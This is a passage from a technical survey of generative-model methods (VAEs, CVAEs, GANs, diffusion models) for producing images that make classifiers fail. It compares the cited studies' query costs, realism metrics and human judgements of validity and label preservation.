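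They tested this on MNIST and on the handwritten letters of EMNIST, with 100 seeds from each and about 300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per dataset. For every seed, people saw the original, SINVAD's image and two images from standard gradient-based attacks on the pixels. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the class on the other side of the boundary. The confusion score is

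5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the seed's class|.

A clear 7, rated 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9, gets a confusion score of 1, while an image rated 3 for both gets a 5. SINVAD produced the most confusing of the four images for 55 per cent of the MNIST seeds and 58 per cent of the EMNIST seeds. Its advantage over the next most confusing method was statistically significant but small to medium.

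Static noise would also get equal ratings for both classes, so Kang and colleagues checked the sum of the two ratings, which would be 2 for noise rated 1 and 1. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 6.55 for its EMNIST images, against 6.24 and 6.44 for real images. This is decent evidence that people saw digits and letters. But the sum can't be used to distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones, because ratings of 5 and 1 have the same sum as 3 and 3.

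A high confusion score means that people did not clearly see the seed's class, so the study supports validity but counts against label preservation, which a robustness test needs. Kang and colleagues wanted such ambiguous images, and they remark that a class-conditional generator like that of Byun and colleagues has difficulty making them. An evaluator who wants undeniable errors would see this difficulty as an advantage of the CVAE.

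Some uses of SINVAD do not depend on the true class of any single image. One is to target a particular wrong class and count how often the search succeeds. Kang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled part of the training data for pairs of classes that classifiers rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1, and retrained the classifier at several levels of mislabelling. At levels up to 10 per cent, the search's success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mislabelling than test error did (0.88 against 0.53 on MNIST, and 0.83 against 0.45 on ImageNet-32). Above 20 per cent, the two measures did about equally well.

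The workshop paper also used house numbers from SVHN to search for images on which two classifiers disagree. If such an image clearly shows one digit, at least one of the classifiers must be wrong. The paper shows only a few of these images, though, and the classifiers will sometimes disagree about digits that people can't read either.

### A CVAE for traffic signs

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich used a CVAE to test a component of self-driving cars. They worked mainly with GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and also with MNIST. Their method starts from random latent vectors and uses the encoder only in training, but it otherwise resembles a search from a real image.

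For the traffic signs, the decoder receives a 16-number latent vector z and a 10-number code for the class y. The training loss is the usual sum of a reconstruction term (here binary cross-entropy) and the KL term. The search keeps y fixed, and z accounts for features such as brightness and size.

The search draws each coordinate of z uniformly between −1 and 1. It then adds a change δ, which starts at zero and follows the gradient of the classifier's loss L for class y:

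δ ← δ + 0.05 · sign(∇L), with every coordinate of δ kept within ±0.5.

After 20 such steps, the method decodes z + δ and submits the image. The gradient makes this a white-box method.

Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 images of each sign, 86,000 in all, in about seven minutes. A convolutional classifier got 76 per cent of them wrong. The error rate was 2.6 per cent for "No Entry", 15.8 per cent for "Stop" and 99.9 per cent for "Bicycles Crossing". They attribute the two low rates to distinctive colours and shapes, and observe that the classifier tended to misclassify signs with few training images more often. The CVAE learned from the same images, so with only 270 examples of "Bicycles Crossing", for example, the classifier may recognise the sign badly or the decoder may draw it badly.

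Speth and colleagues report neither a human study nor an FID score. Their argument for realism is that the decoder's images follow the training distribution. The CVAE failed on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where its reconstructions were so blurred that they did not test a classifier. They also report that drawing z from a Gaussian raised the failure rate, because vectors far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images.

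Their parameter study gives some indirect evidence. At the zero vector, the classifier recognised all 43 signs, so the decoder's central image of each sign is probably good. When the search started there, moves of up to 0.25 per coordinate changed the answer for 14 signs, and moves of up to 0.5 for 28. The range of the starting vectors also mattered a great deal, even without a search:

| Range of each coordinate | Typical length of z | Random images misclassified |
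|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1.2 | 2% |
| ±1 | 2.3 | 8% |
| ±1.5 | 3.5 | 18% |
| ±2 | 4.6 | 33% |

Gaussian vectors of 16 numbers typically have a length of 4, so the default range of ±1 keeps the starting points unusually close to the centre. With ±2, the starting points lie slightly further out than Gaussian vectors, and the classifier fails three times as often on the resulting images as on real test images, where its error rate is 10.9 per cent. Poorly drawn signs would explain at least part of the increase.

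Speth and colleagues argue that, unlike pixel attacks, their method gives a short description of every failure, so failures can be grouped by cause. They did not run a pixel attack for comparison. To test the grouping, they trained a classifier with wrong labels on the 10 per cent of images that had the brightest borders, then clustered the latent vectors of its failures on the "No Passing" sign. The centre of one cluster was within 0.41, in every coordinate, of the average vector for bright-bordered images. For the original classifier, no cluster came closer than 1.09. The search itself produced bright-bordered images only somewhat more often than random sampling did. When 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, about 1,200 of 2,000 searched images of this sign had bright borders, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 random ones.

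### What the search would cost in queries

Speth and colleagues did compare the search with random latent vectors, using the same number of finished images for each. The search found 10 to 75 times as many failures. However, each searched image requires the classifier to process 21 images, one for each step and one at the end. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the reported rates, show the expected number of failures from 21 evaluations.

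| Classifier | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, search | Failures per 21 evaluations, random | Failures per 21 evaluations, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 7.8% | 75.9% | 1.63 | 0.76 |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.2% | 14.7% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

By this measure random drawing does better on the weakest classifier, and the search has a clear lead only on MNIST.

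An evaluator with only query access cannot compute the gradient. If the classifier returns scores, the simplest substitute is to change one coordinate of z at a time and measure the change in the loss. This takes 17 queries per step for a 16-number vector, compared with 12,289 for a search over the 12,288 pixel values of a sign. Twenty steps plus a query for the final image take 341 queries. The same number of random draws would produce about 27 failures on the convolutional sign classifier and 6 on the spatial transformer, while the search would produce at most one. To match random sampling, the search would have to finish within about 10 queries on the first classifier and 25 on the second. A genetic algorithm guided by the margin might need fewer queries than this method, but it would have to use very few to beat random sampling here.

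If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can't compute the loss either, and can only sample at random or use a surrogate model. Speth and colleagues did not test whether their images transfer from one classifier to another.

### Moving an image towards another class

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, never consult the classifier under test while they make an image. They do consult a surrogate. Their generator is JointVAE, a VAE whose latent vector has a continuous and a discrete part, and both parts undergo the same treatment:

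1. Record the mean μ and the spread σ of the latent codes of each class in the training set.
2. Encode a real test image as z.
3. Give the image to the surrogate and note the second most probable class.
4. Mix the image's code with that class's statistics, z′ = αz + β(μ + ησ), and decode z′.

A small neural network learns the noise η. Its loss pushes the surrogate's probability for the second class up to that of the first and penalises differences from the original image in pixel values and local structure.

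Against adversarially trained classifiers, the attack succeeded on about 50 per cent of MNIST images, 46 per cent of CelebA faces and 80 per cent of SVHN house numbers. Upadhyay and Mukherjee compare these rates with published ones for a standard pixel attack, which they list as 59.9 per cent for CelebA and 20.5 per cent for SVHN. They probably swapped these two figures, because Song and colleagues reported 20.5 per cent for CelebA and 59.9 per cent for SVHN. If so, the latent attack has the higher rate on all three datasets.

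The meaning of a success depends on the weights α and β. In an invented example, 4s average −1 and 9s average 1 on one coordinate, and a particular 4 has the code −1.2. With α = 0.6, β = 0.8 and no noise, the new value is 0.6 × (−1.2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, about halfway between the classes. With α = 0, β = 1 and no noise, the new value is 1, the average for 9s, so nothing of the original 4 remains.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee tried both settings on MNIST. The first changed the classifier's answer for about 30 per cent of the images and the second for about 50 per cent, which matches the success rate they report for the dataset. At α = 0, the original image can influence the result only through the choice of the second class and the learned noise. Many of these "failures" may therefore be correct classifications of images that now show the other class. Upadhyay and Mukherjee caption their example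 images with what people saw in them, but they don't report how often people still saw the original class.

### Error or correct reading

In *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), moving latent vectors towards another class produced some decoded images that differed only subtly from the original, some that mixed elements of both classes, and some that looked more like the new class. A changed prediction is an error in the first case and correct in the last.

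The mixed images are the difficult ones. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being right. This depends on the task, so a particular classifier's decision boundary may not run through the truly ambiguous images. Crossing the boundary reveals no error where it does run through them. Where it lies outside the ambiguous region, the classifier mislabels the clear images between the two. The classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which case applies. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and found only 18 that seemed potentially ambiguous.

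SINVAD's objective brings the search to the boundary without distinguishing between the two situations, and its human study suggests that many of the images are ambiguous. Limiting the step size partly addresses this. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) encode a seed image and an image of another class, and by default move three tenths of the way from the seed's code to the other. They use a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list. The method takes one step per image and needs no feedback from the classifier.

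Given 100 seeds and the same budget for each method, it changed the prediction at least once for every seed, while SINVAD did so for 29 to 44 per cent of them. Duan and colleagues also used the features of a general-purpose vision network to measure how far the images drifted from their seeds. On MNIST, the average drift rose from 0.11 at three tenths of the way to about 0.29 at halfway, but the number of changed predictions began to level off by three or four tenths, so longer steps mostly add drift. The drift score does not measure whether the class has changed, and Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as a definite error.

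The three main methods differ as follows.

| | Kang and colleagues | Speth and colleagues | Upadhyay and Mukherjee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Code of a real image | Random latent vector | Code of a real image |
| Source of the intended class | The seed's label | The decoder's label input | The seed's label |
| Access to the tested classifier | Labels | Weights and gradients | None during generation |
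| Evidence of realism | Ratings of 800 images | None beyond the decoder's training | Selected examples |

None of them combines a real starting image with a label input, although a CVAE allows both and Kang and colleagues suggest it as an extension.

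## CVAEs trained to produce misleading images directly, 2019 to 2023

A latent search changes z but not the decoder's weights, which were trained on real images. Several groups have instead included the classifier in the generator's training, so that most latent vectors then decode to images the classifier gets wrong.

### Searching a decoder or retraining it

Let θ stand for the decoder's weights and M for a misclassification loss, which is low when the classifier f gives a wrong answer. The two approaches solve different problems:

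search: for each image, find the z that minimises M( f(G_θ(z, y)) ), with θ fixed;

retraining: find the θ that minimises the average of M( f(G_θ(z, y)) ) over all z, along with terms for realism.

Once a decoder has been retrained to produce misleading images, it makes each new one in a single pass, whereas a search starts again for every image. Wang, He and colleagues compared the two approaches using AT-GAN, a class-conditional GAN that they first trained normally and then retrained against one classifier. Not counting the retraining, it made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while the latent search of Song and colleagues needed at least two and a half minutes. If the retraining took an hour, the search could make up to 24,000 images in that time. Retraining therefore saves time when an evaluator wants a great many images against one classifier, but the evaluator may have to repeat it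 whenever developers replace that classifier.

Retraining also weakens the case that the images are realistic, which depended on the decoder having learned only to match the data. After retraining, an image may fool the classifier because the classifier is weak on images of that kind, or because the new weights have moved the decoder's output away from real images. Limiting z no longer does much to keep images realistic, since an ordinary latent vector can now decode to an unnatural image.

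To limit how much retraining changes the images, Wang, He and colleagues penalise the pixel distance between those that the original and retrained generators produce from the same z and y. They also offer a proof that the two generators' distributions converge as this distance approaches zero, but it wrongly equates a small distance between images with a small difference between probability densities. If the images lie on a thin surface in pixel space, moving that surface slightly can leave the two distributions with no overlap. Keeping the original generator is still useful because the evaluator can show people both images and ask whether the class has changed.

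### The combined loss

For a CVAE, the training loss with a misclassification term is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z) ) + c · M( f(x̂), t ),

where x̂ is the decoded image, t is the wrong class that the classifier should return, and c sets the weight of the new term. The other two terms are the usual CVAE objective with its sign reversed. If the encoder stays fixed, the KL term is constant and drops out.

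An invented example shows the effect of c. The decoder draws a 4, and a single number a describes how far it has closed the gap at the top, from 0 in the real image to 1 for a complete 9. The reconstruction error is a². The classifier's margin is 1 − 4a, so it labels the image a 9 once a exceeds 0.25. If M is the margin, the decoder is trained to minimise a² + c(1 − 4a), which is lowest at a = 2c. The last column shows the result if M is max(margin, 0), which stops falling once the margin reaches zero.

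| Weight c | Gap closed, a | Margin | Gap closed with the capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −3 | 0.25 |

At the lowest weight, the classifier is still right. At a weight of 0.25, it misclassifies a half-closed 4, which some people might also misread. At 0.5, the decoder draws a 9, so the classifier's answer is correct, but the loss still counts the image as a successful attack. The capped loss keeps the drawing at the classifier's boundary no matter how large the weight is.

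Tsai observed this effect in real images in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018). With an uncapped loss, 1s and 7s that were meant to be classified as 2s developed spots at the head and tail, which made them look more like 2s. Tsai prevented this by counting the misclassification loss only for images that did not yet fool the classifier.

However, a cap may not be enough. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) compared the gradients of the ordinary GAN loss and the misclassification loss during training. They scaled both gradients to length one and took their inner product, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For random directions, the inner product would rarely exceed 0.001 in size. When a GAN trained on both losses from the start, the inner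 product tended towards −1, so making an image more misleading also made it less realistic.

The conflict was much weaker when the GAN had first been trained normally. The misclassification term still came to dominate, even though Dunn and colleagues used a loss that gave diminishing reward for extra confidence. Almost all the images fooled the classifier, but they looked noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore applied the misclassification term at only a randomly chosen share of the training steps. Changing this share, which they call the attack rate, trades success against realism much as changing c does. They also retrained BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, to make a classifier return chosen wrong classes. Its Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality for which higher is better, typically fell from 70 to 12.

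*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) uses the training data, rather than the loss, to make the generated images misleading. It trains a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, on images that already carry adversarial perturbations. The model produces new adversarial images that do not correspond to any particular real image.

### Which class the label input stands for

In the search loop, the label y is the class that people should see. A generator trained for targeted attacks also needs a second class t, the wrong answer the classifier should give. Tsai's generator receives both as inputs. Dunn and colleagues give theirs only the class to be shown and train a separate GAN for each wrong answer. A CVAE could also receive only t, but then z or a real starting image would have to supply the class that people see. The evaluator could no longer read the correct answer from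 the label input, and only the reconstruction term would keep the decoder from producing an image that looks like class t.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a CVAE for targeted attacks in *Targeted Adversarial Examples Generating Method Based on cVAE in Black Box Settings*. They wanted to test classifiers without knowing most of their details, and considered existing GAN methods ineffective for targeted attacks in this setting. They report faster generation and a success rate comparable to gradient-based methods in the black-box setting.

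*DCVAE-adv* (Xu and Zhai, 2023) generates misleading images without using originals, which saves memory because it does not have to load them during generation. The method combines what Xu and Zhai call explicit and implicit perturbations, and they present it for both white-box and black-box attacks. In targeted attacks, they report higher success rates and better transfer to other classifiers than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), AdvGAN and AdvGAN++. FGSM changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. AdvGAN, from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), makes a misleading version of an original image in one pass, and AdvGAN++ is its successor.

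Without an original image, there is no human label to carry over and no pixel distance to measure. High targeted success and good transfer cannot replace either. A faulty generator that drew clear images of class t would score almost perfectly on both success and transfer, because every accurate classifier would classify them as t.

### A separate decoder for each wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, studied an attacker who alters images on their way to a classifier and has no opportunity to query it about each one. They used a VAE without labels. After training it normally, they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder to minimise

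‖x̂ − x‖ + c · max( highest other score − score for t, −κ ).

With κ = 0, this is a capped loss like the one in the example, except that the wrong answer has to be t. A larger κ requires t to outscore every other class by a clear margin. They trained ten decoders for each dataset, one for each wrong answer, so each decoder's weights determine its target class. The class that people should see comes from the real image given to the encoder.

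Wang, Li and colleagues reached success rates above 95 per cent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they could use the classifier's weights in training. When they had to train the decoder against a different classifier, the average for targeted attacks fell to about 38 per cent on MNIST and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. The rates also varied with the target, from 18 to 62 per cent on MNIST. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an evaluator without access to the weights could achieve.

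They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, using only images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after ordinary VAE reconstruction. This excludes errors caused by blur alone, although blur may still have brought some images closer to being misclassified.

The image quality results are less favourable. The average pixel change was 3.9 on MNIST, against 2.2 for AdvGAN, and 4.8 on CIFAR-10, against 1.8. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods comparable. They describe their CIFAR-10 images as blurry, attribute the blur to the ordinary VAE's reconstructions, and suggest using a VAE-GAN or Dai and Wipf's two-stage VAE instead. The two-stage VAE's second stage improves new samples rather than reconstructions, so any benefit here would have to come from the model's learned variance.

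Wang, Li and colleagues also report that their decoder is about 10,000 times as fast as attacks that optimise each image. They measured 0.0002 seconds per MNIST image for the decoder and 1.88 seconds for FGSM. But FGSM needs only one gradient per image, and Wang, He and colleagues timed it at 0.3 seconds for 1,000 images, or 0.0003 seconds each. Most of the reported advantage over FGSM therefore probably comes from how Wang, Li and colleagues ran the comparison. The reported speedup is more plausible against methods that take many steps per image.

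### Transfer takes the place of queries

Retraining a decoder by gradient descent requires the classifier's gradients. Estimating them from the classifier's scores one pixel at a time would take 785 queries per MNIST image, or about 47 million for one pass through 60,000 training images.

Wang, Li and colleagues avoid this by training a substitute classifier and then the decoder against it. Their "black-box" success rates therefore measure transfer from the substitute to the target, unlike those of a search guided by the target's outputs. The evaluator can still query the target to label the substitute's training data, as some earlier attacks did, but *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* points out that such attacks rely on transfer. Once trained, the decoder can make images without querying the target, but the evaluator needs one query per image to check whether the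 image fools the target.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that their decoder's images transferred better than AdvGAN's. To keep conditions equal, however, they left out AdvGAN's distillation step, which trains a substitute on the target's answers, so the result does not cover the full AdvGAN method. They also raised κ from 1 to 40 to improve transfer, but this increased the success rate only slightly and did not enlarge the pixel changes.

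MNIST images from the retrained GAN of Wang, He and colleagues transferred moderately well, fooling a second, ordinarily trained classifier 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.5 per cent for a standard multi-step pixel attack. Against an adversarially trained version of that classifier, the GAN's images succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and the pixel attack 4.1 per cent. Wang, He and colleagues caution that less realistic images may transfer better, so a high transfer rate can be a sign that the images are unrealistic.

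An attack can use a substitute classifier without retraining the decoder. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) keeps a large pretrained VAE frozen and uses a substitute to optimise the latent code of each image.

### Whether people saw the intended class

Wang, Li and colleagues showed ten randomly selected examples from each dataset and judged the changes acceptable, but they reported no study with human participants. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's answer changed, whether or not the image still showed its original class.

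Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) included a human evaluation in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*. Their VAE has one encoder that encodes the image and another that learns a slightly shifted code, which the decoder learns to turn into a misleading image within a set distance of the original. With full access to adversarially trained classifiers, the attack fooled them on 97.2 per cent of images from MNIST, 87.6 per cent from SVHN and 84.4 per cent from CelebA.

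Ten people then judged the results for 50 MNIST digits. All of them found the images sound and similar to the originals, and saw nothing that would explain the misclassification. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants saw the misleading images alongside the originals and their clean reconstructions, and answered yes-or-no questions. Someone who has just seen the original 4 may accept a distorted copy that they would have read as a 9 if shown it alone.

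Dunn and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to name the digit. People saw the intended digit in 80 per cent of images made to cause any error in a classifier with certified robustness, and in 90 per cent of those made for an ordinary classifier. In a separate test, people had to pick the one generated image out of ten. They failed about 50 per cent of the time for the certified classifier and about 60 per cent for the ordinary one. If the generated images had been indistinguishable from the others, people would have failed 90 per cent of the time.

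They also collected misclassified images from the same GAN without the retraining. People saw the intended digit in only 66 per cent of these, compared with 80 per cent after retraining. The improvement is surprising because the misclassification loss works against realism. Few images from an ordinary generator fool a good classifier, and in a large share of those that do, the generator has probably failed to draw the intended digit. Retraining adds many correctly drawn digits that the classifier gets wrong, which reduces that share even if the generator draws no better.

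## What people see in the generated failures, 2023 and 2024

Dunn and colleagues measured how often people saw the intended digit by asking them to name the digit. Many studies of generated images instead use measures of realism that don't require human judges, such as the FID, an autoencoder's error in reproducing an image, or the image's likelihood under a generative model. None of these measures shows which class people see, and each can also be inaccurate about whether an image looks real.

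### Scores for whole sets of images

The FID compares two sets of images and, as *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out, returns a single number, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which of 1,000 apparent failures to discard. It also doesn't depend on the intended labels. If equal numbers of 4s and 9s were requested and a CVAE drew each in place of the other, it would produce the same set of images as a correct CVAE and get the same FID.

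The FID also depends on Inception V3, the network that supplies the image features. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered the FID substantially without improving the images, by matching how often the network's most probable classes occurred in the real and generated sets. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) adds that features trained for recognition tend to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. Such features are therefore a doubtful basis for evaluating VAEs, whose main fault is blur. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now appear to surpass real validation images when judged by FID alone. The paper proposes a score based on six networks, but does not present it as a replacement for human evaluation.

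Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They paid over 1,000 people to look at one image at a time and say whether it was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators. None of 17 metrics correlated strongly with how often people made mistakes. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, although GANs often had the better FID. On CIFAR-10, diffusion models fooled people most, followed by GANs and then VAEs.

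Even this experiment measured only realism, not validity. Riccio and Tonella note that people may still recognise an animal in an extremely unrealistic, digitally altered photograph of a dog, which would make the image valid.

### Why one VAE is a weak check on another

Validators are programs that accept or reject images one at a time. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built one from a VAE whose decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel. The validator encodes an image, decodes the result and calculates how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. It rejects the image if this probability is below a threshold.

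Dola and colleagues needed invalid images to set the threshold, so they took them from other datasets. They used the clothes of Fashion-MNIST for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 for the house numbers of SVHN. The MNIST validator misjudged fewer than 2 per cent of either the digits or the clothes. But when a digit generator fails, it is likely to produce a badly drawn digit, which is much harder to tell from a valid digit than a shoe is.

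A generative model's likelihood can be misleading even for images that look nothing like its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that VAEs and two other kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirmed the problem for VAEs. An image can have high density without being typical, as the zero vector does under a Gaussian prior. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on them do not have this problem.

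A VAE validator can also accept unrealistic images because another VAE generated them. Suppose the two VAEs were trained on the same digits, and both decoders produce the same grey smear for latent points between a plain 7 and a barred 7. The validator encodes the smear, decodes it to nearly the same smear, and accepts it because the reconstruction error is small. A real 7 with an unusual, sharp serif may get a larger error. If the generator and validator used the same decoder, each generated image would have a latent vector that reproduced it exactly, whether or not the image was realistic. The validator's error would then measure only how well its encoder found that vector.

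In their main experiment, Dola and colleagues added a VAE's reconstruction probability to the objective of DeepXplore, a program that alters the pixels of real images. They report that the combined method produced only valid images and, on MNIST, 5.6 times as many of them as DeepXplore alone. However, the experiment is partly circular because the same VAE guided the search and judged the images, and no people checked the results.

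They also used a second kind of model, PixelCNN++, to check images from existing test generators, including DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to real images. The VAE rejected 36 to 46 per cent of the MNIST images that DLFuzz made against three of the classifiers, and less than 1 per cent of those it made against a fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. Riccio and Tonella later showed 100 DLFuzz digits to people, and two assessors agreed on 99 of them, judging all 99 valid.

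Invalid images can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate. In one example from Dola and colleagues, coverage was 0.69 for 100 valid DeepXplore images and rose to 0.81 when they added 100 images that their VAE had rejected as invalid.

### Validators compared with 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared this validator and another, SelfOracle, with human judgement. SelfOracle, which needs no invalid examples, fits a curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images and rejects an image whose error is extremely rare among them. The test images came from five generators and were meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two people judged each image, and the human figures exclude images on which they disagreed.

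The results for SINVAD show how far the validators and people can differ. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced its VAE with BigGAN.

| Dataset | Accepted by the two validators | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% and 100% | 100% | 58% |
| SVHN | 100% and 100% | 90% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 100% and 100% | 60% | 83% |

On SVHN, the assessors agreed that 67 images showed house numbers, but only about six of these still showed a 5. The validators could not detect this because they only check whether an image resembles the training data, which includes all ten digits.

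The ImageNet result has a different cause. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough small features to reproduce almost any image, including an incoherent patchwork. Both validators accepted every ImageNet image from every generator. The human figure for SINVAD is uncertain because the assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 images, six of which they considered valid.

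The validators matched human judgement in 78 per cent of cases overall, but some results were very poor. People agreed that 75 of the DeepXplore digits were valid and 18 were invalid. The validator of Dola and colleagues accepted only 10 of the valid digits and all 18 of the invalid ones. DeepXplore's brightness changes had made some images almost entirely black or white, and a VAE can probably reproduce a plain image more easily than a legible digit on a noisy background.

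Human labels also contain errors. DLFuzz changes images only slightly, yet people saw the original digit in only half of its valid SVHN images. The photographs are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread unaltered ones too. Riccio and Tonella did not measure how often this happens, nor did Maryam and colleagues in their later study. Song and colleagues had already measured it for MNIST.

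### Three kinds of generator under one genetic search

Maryam and colleagues also had people judge the images when they ran the genetic search described earlier with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. The five tasks were based on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". Each generator supplied 100 starting images per task, and only those the classifier labelled correctly were usable as seeds.

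They tried two initial sizes for the random changes to the latent vector, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the range of a generator's latent values. If the values ran from −4 to 4, the sizes would be 0.0008 and 0.008.

The study had 364 participants, and two of them judged each image. For digits and CIFAR-10, they could choose any of the ten classes or say that the image showed none. The table shows the results for the 100 starting images with the larger step. Each cell gives, in order, the number of usable seeds, misclassified images found from them, images that people considered valid, and valid images that kept their label.

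| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 99 → 73 → 36 | 99 → 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 66 → 26 → 8 | 84 → 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza | 25 → 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 73 → 63 |

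With the MNIST VAE, the search found a misclassified image for every usable seed, but people confirmed only 36 of the 99 images as valid images of the original digit. Of the rest, 26 failed the validity check and 37 were valid but showed another digit.

The 26 images include those on which the two assessors disagreed, because Maryam and colleagues calculate validity as a share of all misclassified images. Riccio and Tonella left such images out of the total, so their 100 per cent validity for SINVAD on MNIST is not directly comparable with the 74 per cent here.

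On CIFAR-10, the VAE lost most of its images before the search began. The classifier, whose listed accuracy is 86 per cent, correctly labelled only 39 of the 100 decoded copies of real photographs. The diffusion model started with 87 usable seeds and ended with 37 confirmed failures, about seven times as many as the GAN's five. (The text of the study says up to 32 times, which its own counts do not support.)

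Counting misclassifications alone would have reversed the ranking on SVHN, where the diffusion model produced the most misclassified images (95) but the fewest confirmed failures (four). Maryam and colleagues suggest that diffusion models gain little from datasets with low resolution and limited variation. They used Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, and fine-tuned it for five epochs on each dataset. They also gave the text prompt less weight during the search than when making the seeds, which may have let the class change more easily.

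The GANs and diffusion models generate their starting images from random latent vectors, so a clear picture of the requested class that the classifier gets wrong is already a failure. But the procedure required the classifier to label the starting image correctly, so it discarded all such images without asking people about them. On CIFAR-10, it discarded 31 of the GAN's 100 starting images, some of which may have been legitimate failures.

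### Queries and computing time

Each round submits 25 images, so the reported averages give a rough number of images submitted per confirmed failure. The table lists this number for the larger step, along with the time needed to generate the images one after another.

| Task and generator | Queries per confirmed failure | Generation time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | about 4,400 | 1 second |
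| MNIST, GAN | about 6,400 | 4 seconds |
| MNIST, diffusion model | about 5,000 | 81 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, VAE | about 5,000 | 13 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, GAN | about 9,200 | 16 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model | about 900 | 28 minutes |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is the best choice when queries are limited but the worst when computing time is limited. On MNIST, it has no advantage under either limit. Its latent vector has 16,384 numbers, far more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so searching it instead of the pixels does not reduce the number of dimensions. The VAE and GAN figures for CIFAR-10 are based on only four and five confirmed failures, respectively, and could easily change in a second run.

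### The smaller step and the ImageNet classes

The smaller step used the same seeds, so each cell in the next table lists the misclassified images first, then the valid ones, then those that kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 → 2 → 2 | 8 → 6 → 5 | 44 → 20 → 6 |
| SVHN | 33 → 17 → 7 | 36 → 11 → 5 | 66 → 26 → 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 → 17 → 5 | 46 → 21 → 4 | 78 → 47 → 29 |
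| Teddy bear | 14 → 11 → 9 | 85 → 63 → 23 | 86 → 79 → 39 |
| Pizza | 25 → 23 → 21 | 87 → 77 → 36 | 71 → 70 → 65 |

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation across all the generators. The larger step raised the VAE's confirmed failures on MNIST from two to 36, but it lowered the number in some other cases. The diffusion model's confirmed failures on SVHN fell from 15 out of 66 misclassified images to four out of 95, and the VAE's on "pizza" fell from 21 out of 25 to 15 out of 25.

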